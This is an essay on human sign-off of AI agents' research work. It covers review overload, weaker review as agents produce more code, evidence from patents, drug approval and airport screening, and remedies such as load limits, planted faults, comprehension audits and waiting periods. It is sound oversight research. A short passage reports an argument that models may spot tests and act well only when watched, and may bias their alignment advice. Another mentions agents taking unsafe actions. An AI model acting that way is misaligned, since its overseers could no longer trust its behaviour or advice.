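As agents produce more work, reviewers are more likely to get more requests than they can review carefully. Paying more attention could help a reviewer who approves out of habit, but it would not help one who has too many requests. When reviewers are overloaded, a sign-off rule's effect on speed depends on whether requests wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each one.

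### Five times the code, twice the comments

The largest set of figures comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 study by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield. It covers 2,135 code repositories that 224 organisations working on AI share on GitHub. The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left any trace in these projects, with the nine months to June 2026. Between those periods, merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 to 162,000 per quarter, partly because many more projects were active.

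Individual programmers also submitted much more code. Among 337 regular contributors, the median per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The increase was 202% among those with some detected AI use and 132% among the rest, many of whom had probably used AI without leaving a trace.

The table compares merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from June 2026, excluding accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. The figures per pull request are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

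| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by a person other than the author | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average length when reviewed, in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People were about as likely as before to review a change in which the study detected no AI use. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier level for those changes, and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. Compliance with a rule that required only a human review would have shown almost no decline.

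Most of the fall in comments per line of code came from longer pull requests. Pull requests became 65% longer, and reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each. AI-assisted pull requests got as many comments each as the others, spread over more code. One would expect this if reviewers give each pull request similar attention whatever its size. In total, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments per month as in early 2024, on nearly five times as much code.

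Human review was rarer for "fleet operators", Bodkin and colleagues' term for the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. People reviewed roughly half of their changes in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. Much of that fall reflects new projects entering the data, since the June figure was 44% in projects that were active throughout. The study didn't look at what the changes contained, and some may have been routine updates that nobody needed to read closely.

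Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and automatic checks may now catch many of the small faults that people used to comment on. The line counts also include machine-generated files, which few people would read. Still, earlier research cited in the study found that software reviewed by more people had fewer defects after release, so the comments probably measure something useful.

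The figures for AI use are certainly too low. The study found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, but OpenAI's Codex often leaves none, and some common ways of merging code erase them. Part of the decline among changes without detected AI use may therefore come from AI-written code. Review of company code may also differ from review of open-source code. An AI lab can pay people to review and hold them responsible for what they approve, but it is under more pressure to move quickly.

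### Unread code at Anthropic and OpenAI

No lab publishes comparable figures, so the evidence from inside the companies is mostly what staff say. An employee quoted in Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was at step 3 on a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4", as Bodkin and colleagues report. At step 3, automatic reviews do most of the checking and people handle only the exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents work at once, and Claude starts most of them.

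The OpenAI researcher known as roon describes having "no choice but to ask another astra", one of the company's models, to read what the first one has produced. Daniel Selsam, who also admits to barely looking at raw code, writes that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". If so, an approver who asked a colleague to explain a change might get an explanation that came from another model.

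Selsam also argues that this matters for safety. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that they will seem well behaved whether or not they are, and that they may already bias their advice about alignment. Researchers who relied only on such models to understand the work would have trouble noticing.

These are a few people's impressions, and those who find the change striking are the most likely to write about it. Some of their colleagues think it is an improvement. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, considers OpenAI's review models better than people at finding errors and security flaws, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. An automatic security scan checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks the ones it flags. Sottiaux wants people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making, preferably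 before anyone writes it. The code matters much less once they agree on what the software must do and within what limits.

When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had let all of those bugs through.

Sottiaux's approach works best when a test can show whether the software does what people agreed on, and less well for research results, where a good score can come from chance, as in Owen and Bye's test.

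InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by the OpenAI engineer Brian Yang on ChatGPT's advertising system, which agents built with no human-written code. The team relied on several layers of tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang said the problems included sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. Reviewing in batches saves time, but it makes it easier to approve a change without reading it.

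None of this shows how many faults get through. Chan and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that there was little data on how often errors introduced by AI get past human review. Evidence of how a shortage of time affects decisions has to come from older kinds of review.

### Less time per decision

The US Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on each application, and cuts that number by 10% to 15% with each promotion. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. Applications are assigned almost at random, so newly promoted examiners do not get easier ones, and the cuts come close to an experiment in giving reviewers less time.

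Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion raised the share of applications that an examiner granted. By grade 14, the same examiner granted 18.6 percentage points more than at grade 7, or 10.3 points more after allowing for years of experience. After promotion, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to prepare.

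The extra patents seem to have been worse. After promotions that cut their review time, examiners approved inventions that were less likely to also win patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

The power to sign off alone, which comes with the highest promotions, can't explain the whole rise in grant rates, because they had already risen with lower promotions. Frakes and Wasserman also used pay rises that left hours unchanged to help separate the effect of time from the effect of promotion in general.

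These results change how to interpret Lemley and Sampat's finding that experienced examiners approve more applications. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners and separated the effect of promotions from that of years of service. They found that approval rates rose during an examiner's first few years, then fell, and after 14 years were about where they started. Much of the apparent effect of habit when comparing junior and senior examiners may therefore be due to a shortage of time. An AI lab that wanted its experienced approvers to stay strict might do better to protect their review time than to replace them every year.

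Patent examiners short of time err towards approval because US law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give reasons to refuse it, and a refusal takes longer to write. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applicants are no more likely to appeal against refusals by hurried examiners than other refusals, so there is little sign that haste also makes examiners refuse good applications.

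When refusing is easier than approving, reviewers with many cases can end up refusing them with little scrutiny. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the US health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. According to the report, software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

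A doctor signed each of those refusals, but at 1.2 seconds the software was making the decision, and the signature added almost no delay or scrutiny. Approvers at an AI lab would be more likely to rush to approve than to refuse, because a refusal needs an explanation and disappoints a colleague.

Deadlines can rush review even when reviewers are experts and the stakes are high. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before these dates. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times.

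This evidence is weaker than the patent study's because nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. Reviewers might take until the last week to decide on a drug with doubtful evidence, and that drug might be riskier however long they took. Agency staff also disputed the data behind an earlier version of the finding. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with a sign-off rule that lets unanswered requests through after two days, because busy reviewers would then face a deadline for every decision.

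### Why reviewers miss rare faults

When there is more work to review, each review gets shorter. If the agents are also getting better, faults become rarer, which makes reviewers more likely to miss the ones that remain.

Psychologists have measured the effect with tasks that resemble luggage screening. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. People who seldom found a tool gave up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

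People still missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare. In 1,000 pictures, a 7% miss rate on 500 tools means 35 misses, while a 30% miss rate on ten tools means three. But a company could overestimate its reviewers if it measures how well they do when faults are common and assumes they will do as well when faults are rare.

The students in such experiments had little reason to care, and some of their misses were probably slips of the finger after a long run of "no" answers, but professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to radiologists' ordinary work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

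The reason for stopping early should also apply to code review, although it is a different task from looking at pictures and a reviewer can run tests or ask questions. Someone who has found nothing in the last 200 requests has little reason to spend another twenty minutes on the next one, especially with 50 more waiting. Naito (2026) similarly argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that more accurate AI reduces the work of checking largely because people check less.

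### When a queue forms instead

This suggests that when there is more to review, the quality of review may fall before research slows. People notice delays quickly, because a researcher whose experiment is waiting will complain the same day. A hurried review looks like a careful one until something goes wrong, and even then people may not trace the failure to the review.

The open-source data support the inference for people who already belong to a project. Regular contributors submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024 and got 2.73 times as much merged. Review did not hold these contributors back by much, however it may have changed.

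Across all contributors, however, the share of pull requests merged within eight weeks fell from 75% in early 2024 to 57% in the second quarter of 2026, and the number left unmerged rose from about 18,000 to 124,000. Most of these were probably refused or ignored by maintainers, or abandoned by the programmers, rather than just late, since in earlier quarters more than 97% of merges had happened within eight weeks.

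The difference is probably due to who was asking for review. The number of people submitting code to these projects had quadrupled, and many of them must have been strangers. A maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request more easily than a colleague's. Requests in an AI lab come from colleagues, so review there will probably be more like review of the regular contributors' code.

The Patent Office has both a queue and hurried reviews. Frakes and Wasserman note that applicants may wait several years for a decision on which an examiner spends 19 hours on average. The office fixes the hours per application, so when applications rise, the queue gets longer but the time for each review stays the same. That time was already too short for a thorough examination.

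Refused applicants can also file again, which adds to the backlog. In a proposal published by The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, Frakes and Wasserman recommend limiting repeat applications as well as giving examiners more time. Jotwell reports their estimate that the extra examination would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs. A lab that didn't limit repeat requests would have the same problem, particularly if an agent could rewrite a refused request in seconds.

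Academic conferences have fixed deadlines rather than fixed reviewing hours, and the quality of their reviews seems to have suffered. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, without human help. At two other major conferences in 2025, about one in twenty of the papers that passed review contained at least two references that were probably invented.

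In these cases, more requests mean a longer queue if reviewers must spend a set number of hours on each, and less time per request if they must answer by a set date. If a sign-off rule sets neither the hours nor the date, the reviewer's employer can choose. An AI company has reason to choose faster reviews, because it loses more from a visible delay than from a fault that may never come to light.

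Institutions can also accept fewer requests. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, did this when submissions surged. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 the site limited each person to two submissions a month. arXiv could do so because it gains little from an extra paper. An AI lab could limit its agents too, but it would give up the speed it uses them for.

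### How AI companies have dealt with their queues

Code review has become a bottleneck at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic. ShiftMag's *OpenAI Shares How They’re Turning Engineers into AI Team Leads* describes how the slowest part of the Codex team's work moved from writing code to reviewing it. So work did slow at first, and both companies responded by handing much of the reviewing to AI.

Hiring more reviewers would probably not have solved the problem for long. Naito compares the work waiting for review (the number of requests multiplied by the time each one needs) with the hours reviewers have. If the work grows by a fixed percentage every year and the hours don't, growth offsets a doubling of the hours once the work has doubled too, which takes 2.6 years at 30% a year. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic grew about eightfold in roughly two years. If the need for review grew as fast,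 it would offset a doubling of reviewers per engineer in about eight months.

Lines of code overstate the need for review, so the real figure is probably longer. Naito's model is also theoretical and meant for institutions such as courts and patent offices that cannot control how much people send them, whereas a lab decides how many agents it runs. The calculation mainly shows that a lab that keeps adding agents must keep adding reviewers at the same rate, or let each one do less.

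Even when hurried review keeps research moving at first, some of the time saved may be lost later. Every, an online technology publication, describes an infrastructure team at OpenAI that has to maintain systems employees across the company built with AI. When one fails, this team has to deal with it because, as team member Tang says, "Nobody owns it anymore except us." The team first responded by using Codex for this work too.

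Selsam lists other things that still hold research back, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments and waiting for large ones to finish. A fault that a reviewer misses can make both worse, because researchers may spend weeks on a false result or have to repeat a long training run. An afternoon of careful review would sometimes have taken less time. But a review delays the current project, while a missed fault may set back another team months later, so a manager under pressure has little reason to consider that later harm.

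## What would make an approval a real check, and what would that cost in time?

A reviewer may approve a faulty request because they lack time, because nothing has gone wrong for weeks, or because they no longer understand the work. Even a reviewer who understands the work may approve the request to avoid disappointing the colleague who asked. These failures need different remedies, most of which take time.

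### A limit on each reviewer's load

The most direct answer to hurried review is to limit how much reviewers take on and make everything else wait. Naito proposes such a cap for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Each institution decides the total hours its reviewers will spend on review, for example 100 a week. A request counts as finished only when somebody has examined it to the required depth, and unfinished work carries over to the next week. The institution sets the total by comparing past workloads with past error rates and staying below the point where errors start to rise.

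The cap protects the quality of review but does nothing about the queue:

backlog next week = backlog this week + new work − hours available

Each week, the review backlog changes by the hours of review that new requests need minus the hours reviewers have, though it can't fall below zero. If new requests need 110 hours of review a week and reviewers have 100, the backlog grows by ten hours every week. After a year it is 520 hours, and a new request waits more than five weeks.

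Agents in an AI lab would send fewer new requests while waiting for approval, so research would end up moving only as fast as review, as it did at the invented company. A load limit would have kept that company from switching to six-minute reviews.

Counting requests is easier than counting hours, but people can respond by making each request bigger. When the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims (statements of what a patent covers) in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito would therefore score each request on several countable features. The institution divides each feature by its usual value, raises any result below one to one, and multiplies the results. In the simplest version, a code change with twice the usual number of lines, files and experiments would score 8, and one with ten times the usual lines and nothing else unusual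 would score 10. Nobody has tested such a score against the time reviews take.

EU rules let airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The limit need not delay passengers, because a colleague can take over the screen. An AI lab could rotate its reviewers in the same way, but only if it had enough people who understood the work.

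### Faults planted on purpose

Limiting reviewers' workload gives them time but doesn't show whether they use it well. A company can measure that by planting errors in the review queue. Airports have long done this with software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. EU rules require more training for screeners who find too few of these items.

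Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the planted images went with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones.

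Some planted images are probably too easy to spot because they look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

Seeded errors can also keep reviewers alert, since people miss more faults when faults are rare. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. But seeding may also lead airport screeners to relax once the system tells them that an image contains no planted item, so Buser and colleagues want airports to keep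 doing covert tests as well.

An AI lab could use the airport figures to estimate roughly how long seeding would take to give useful results. The airport planted items in 2.9% of images, and Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a rough comparison between people, or about 200 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company examines 16 requests a day and 3% of them contain a planted fault. Collecting 100 results for that reviewer would take about 208 working days. All ten reviewers together would produce 100 results in 21 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The company could therefore find out in about a month whether its review works, but would need most of a year to identify weak reviewers.

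The planted requests also take up 3% of the reviewers' time, which matters little if they have time to spare. But if a single reviewer is already busy 90% of the time, the planted requests raise the average wait in the textbook queue described earlier from nine review times to almost thirteen.

Good seeded errors for AI research are also harder to make than pictures of guns. Bugs that make a test fail are easy to plant, but reviewers usually notice them. The company would need silent faults, such as a write-up that leaves out failed runs or test questions that have leaked into the training data. Someone who knows the project would have to invent each one and keep it out of real training runs.

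### Examining the people instead of the code

A reviewer with plenty of time can still fail because nobody, including the team that made the request, understands what the agents did. Bodkin and colleagues propose a remedy in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it, much like a thesis defence. Schulman's idea of a quiz before approval is similar, except that the AI system would set the quiz.

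The auditors choose a contribution, a unit of work such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model learns. A contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The auditors can choose one at random, or because it is important or unusual, or because the records suggest that people barely looked at it. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

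The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The standard is highest for the design, the code and the reasons behind each decision, and lower for the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. Auditors grade what the team understood when it accepted the work, so people must say if they learned an answer afterwards.

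A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it, including releases to its own staff, until the team has repaired its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

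Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance that every one of them passes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the company needs 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and the company needs 90 to reach 99%. These figures hold only if failures are independent of each other. They may not be, since a team that doesn't understand one experiment may not understand the next.

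A set of audits large enough to find one failure can still miss most of them. If 250 of 1,000 contributions would fail, 17 audits would find about four and miss the other 246. The audits can reveal that a company is losing its understanding of its research, and they give staff a reason to keep up, but they would be a poor filter for individual faults. They also test only understanding. Under the proposed grading rules, an error of scientific judgement is not a failure, so a team that made a reckless decision could pass if it explained the decision clearly.

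The meetings would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from two outside auditors and 150 hours from the lab's staff, excluding the auditors' initial training. Work would have to stop only if a team failed its audit or the meeting didn't happen in time.

Most of the delay would come from preparation, because any contribution might be audited, so people would have to understand all of them. Suppose a lab produces 400 contributions a quarter and someone has to spend ten extra hours reading each. The reading would take 4,000 hours a quarter, the full-time work of about eight people. If the lab's researchers don't have time for this, they would have to run fewer agents.

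No company had piloted the audits when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026, so these time estimates are guesses. It is also unclear how well different auditors would agree on a grade. A pilot in which every team passed would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect that they don't.

### Making someone answer for the decision

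A signature could improve a review if the person who signs expects to answer for it later. Psychologists tested this in the 1990s, with mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with computer aids that sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for how they used the aids had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the aids against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. That comparison is weaker evidence, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

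The same psychologists had more success with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or their overall performance. In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

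So accountability can help, at least in laboratory experiments. Professional pilots may have gained nothing from it because they already felt responsible for the aircraft, and the same could be true of senior researchers. It probably also matters what approvers are accountable for, since a manager who judges them on how quickly they clear the queue is holding them accountable for speed rather than careful review.

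Asking approvers to write down their reasons may be an unreliable way to hold them to account. The pilots were likely to "remember" signs of trouble that had never appeared, and approvers who write their accounts after the decision may likewise include checks they did not make. It would be useful to compare those accounts with records of which files the approvers opened, although even a reviewer who opens the right file can misread it.

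The more accountability worries approvers, the more delay it adds. An approver who could lose their job over a bad training run will ask for more evidence and refuse more often, sometimes without good reason. Accountability can also be unfair. Bodkin and colleagues discuss what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. They want audits to have consequences for the organisation but not for individual careers, partly so that staff will admit what they don't know. Punishing individuals for failed audits might make approvers more careful, but it might also make staff less honest.

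### Help from AI

A lab that can't find enough reviewers will want AI to help the ones it has. The review agents described earlier found many bugs that people had missed, so this could make review faster and better. The danger is that reviewers would defer to the agent that checked the work instead of the agent that did it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing its top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. On those 76, people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. This pattern did not appear when they worked through smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

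An explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily make an approval a real check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which they helped because checking the AI's output was much easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check a list of every run of an experiment with a link to each log, but not three well-written paragraphs on why the result is sound. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

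The best-supported precaution is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and the earlier experiment with mock criminal cases also supports it. But it takes away most of the time AI was supposed to save. If reviewers at the invented company read the AI's findings first and finish in 15 minutes instead of 30, the team can handle 320 requests a day instead of 160. If they spend 30 minutes reaching their own view and then five minutes reading the AI's findings, the team can handle 137 a day.

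AI help can restore review capacity when its findings are quick to verify. Many bug reports are, because the reviewer can run the code and watch it fail. AI help is less useful when the AI reports no problem, because checking that means redoing the review, and a reviewer with 50 requests waiting will seldom do so.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A company could avoid much of the delay by requiring approval only for large training runs and for using new models in research. Reviewers would then have days for each decision. Claude Code users' responses to plans and to single commands suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions.

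Suppose the hypothetical company stops requiring approval for each experiment, and its ten reviewers instead spend ten working days on each new model, or 800 hours per decision. If the agents can't use the model during the review, those two weeks add 23% to a 60-day development cycle. That is a long delay for one approval, but far less than the fivefold slowdown from approving every experiment.

The weakness of this approach is that each large decision depends on thousands of small ones that no person has approved. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Someone who approves a training run based on its plan makes the same assumption. The reviewers would do better to spend part of their 800 hours on a random sample of the underlying experiments, or to wait for the results of comprehension audits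 of the work behind the run.

It would also be hard to tell whether the reviewers were any good. A reviewer who makes six such decisions a year would need more than 16 years to see 100 seeded errors, even if every request contained one. The company could test reviewers on past cases with known faults, but they would know they were being tested.

### Whom the approver works for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of aircraft, and has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing had a unit for this work, and the company appointed and paid its staff. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 45.

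The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings activated it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had passed. Its final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, long enough to be catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

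This doesn't prove that delegation caused the crashes. Most US aircraft certified with the help of manufacturers' staff have been very safe, and Boeing employees also withheld information about MCAS from the FAA's own specialists. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so working for the government didn't guarantee independence either. But an approver inside an AI company would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, because they would know things outsiders don't and report to a manager who wants the project to go ahead.

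Drug regulation shows what a more independent check can do. Under a US law from 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly declared the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, and was still doing so in late 1961 when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it.

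The burden of proof affects what happens when reviewers are short of time. Patent examiners must justify a refusal, so hurried examiners grant more patents. If the applicant has to convince the reviewer, an unconvinced or overworked reviewer can leave the request pending. A shortage of time then slows research instead of making review more lenient, unless a deadline pushes the reviewer towards approval, as may have happened at the FDA.

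The FDA's approval requirement does slow companies down. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (Sacks et al., 2014) covers 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. Another 71 were approved later, with a median delay of 435 days after the first refusal, and the remaining 80 had not been approved by the end of the study. Much of that time went into supplying better evidence, such as a trial with a suitable dose. A 435-day delay in AI research would span several generations of models.

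An AI regulator would also have less evidence to judge by than a drug regulator. A drug company can test a product on thousands of patients before selling it, and the FDA has decades of experience judging such trials. Nobody has an equally trusted test of whether a model is safe to use in research. If labs had to prove that a model was safe and no evidence could do so, the approval requirement would amount to a ban.

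### Why companies would weaken these measures

A company under pressure to go faster could keep each of these safeguards in name but remove the part that takes time.

| Measure | Main cost in time | How a company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Load limits | Work waits whenever reviewers are full | Count requests instead of hours |
| Seeded errors | A few per cent of review time, plus the work of making them | Plant faults that are easy to spot |
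| Comprehension audits | Staff must study work they would otherwise accept unread | Give teams more notice, or choose lenient auditors |
| Personal accountability | More questions and refusals | Judge approvers on speed as well |
| AI help | Little or none, unless people must decide first | Show reviewers the AI's verdict first |
| Fewer, larger gates | Days or weeks per decision | Approve a plan without checking the work behind it |
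| Independent approval | Time to inform outsiders and satisfy their objections | Withhold information, or end their access |

Applicants also fight such limits openly. In 2007 the US Patent Office adopted a rule that limited how many claims an applicant could make as of right. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to put similar pressure on comprehension audits. They point out that few organisations can do these audits, and that those organisations mostly depend on labs to give them access voluntarily, so an auditor that fails a lab may lose that access. They would prefer a law that applies to all competing labs and doesn't let a lab choose its own auditor.

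Companies have some reason to want effective review anyway, since a corrupted training run can waste months of computing. Boeing had a stronger reason. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, far longer than a proper examination of MCAS would have taken. But while developing the aircraft, Boeing had to weigh certain time pressure against only a possible accident. An AI company faces the same kind of choice when it decides how many hours to give its reviewers.

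## How does sign-off compare with waiting periods and compute limits?

A waiting period is a fixed time, such as 60 days, during which a company may not use a new model for research that makes later models more capable. Its main attraction is that the company can't shorten it, whereas it can shorten a sign-off review by giving its reviewers fewer hours. The other leading proposal is a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. Unlike sign-off, neither proposal relies on anyone reading a request carefully.

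### Waiting before a new model may do research

Amodei proposed the best-known waiting period on 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for a federal law. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. He does not object to AI doing mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data, but he wants the law to set a limit somewhere short of full recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage.

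Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

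During a waiting period, a company can continue its research with its previous model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so that developing the next one takes 120 days, then 60, 30 and 15. With a 14-day wait, the company spends the first 14 days of each stretch working at half the speed the new model would allow, so it loses seven days per model, or 28 days over four models. Those seven days add only 6% to the first stretch but almost half to the last, so a waiting period has little effect while progress is slow and more as it speeds up.

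The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under its proposal, companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public might then get a new model before the company's own research agents, which currently get it first.

### Limiting the computing power for research

The same group proposed the compute cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates it with an invented company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. Most of the rest goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

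Capabilities research here means training models, running experiments, producing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Including the agents matters for automated research because a company subject to the cap could not make up for fewer experiments by running more agents.

The group's earlier version set minimums instead of a maximum. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

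### How long the delays might be

Lifland and colleagues estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over the research. It tracks two milestones: an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which would fully automate that research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
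|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Cap of 15% on capabilities research | An intelligence explosion (very fast, self-reinforcing progress) | About a year |

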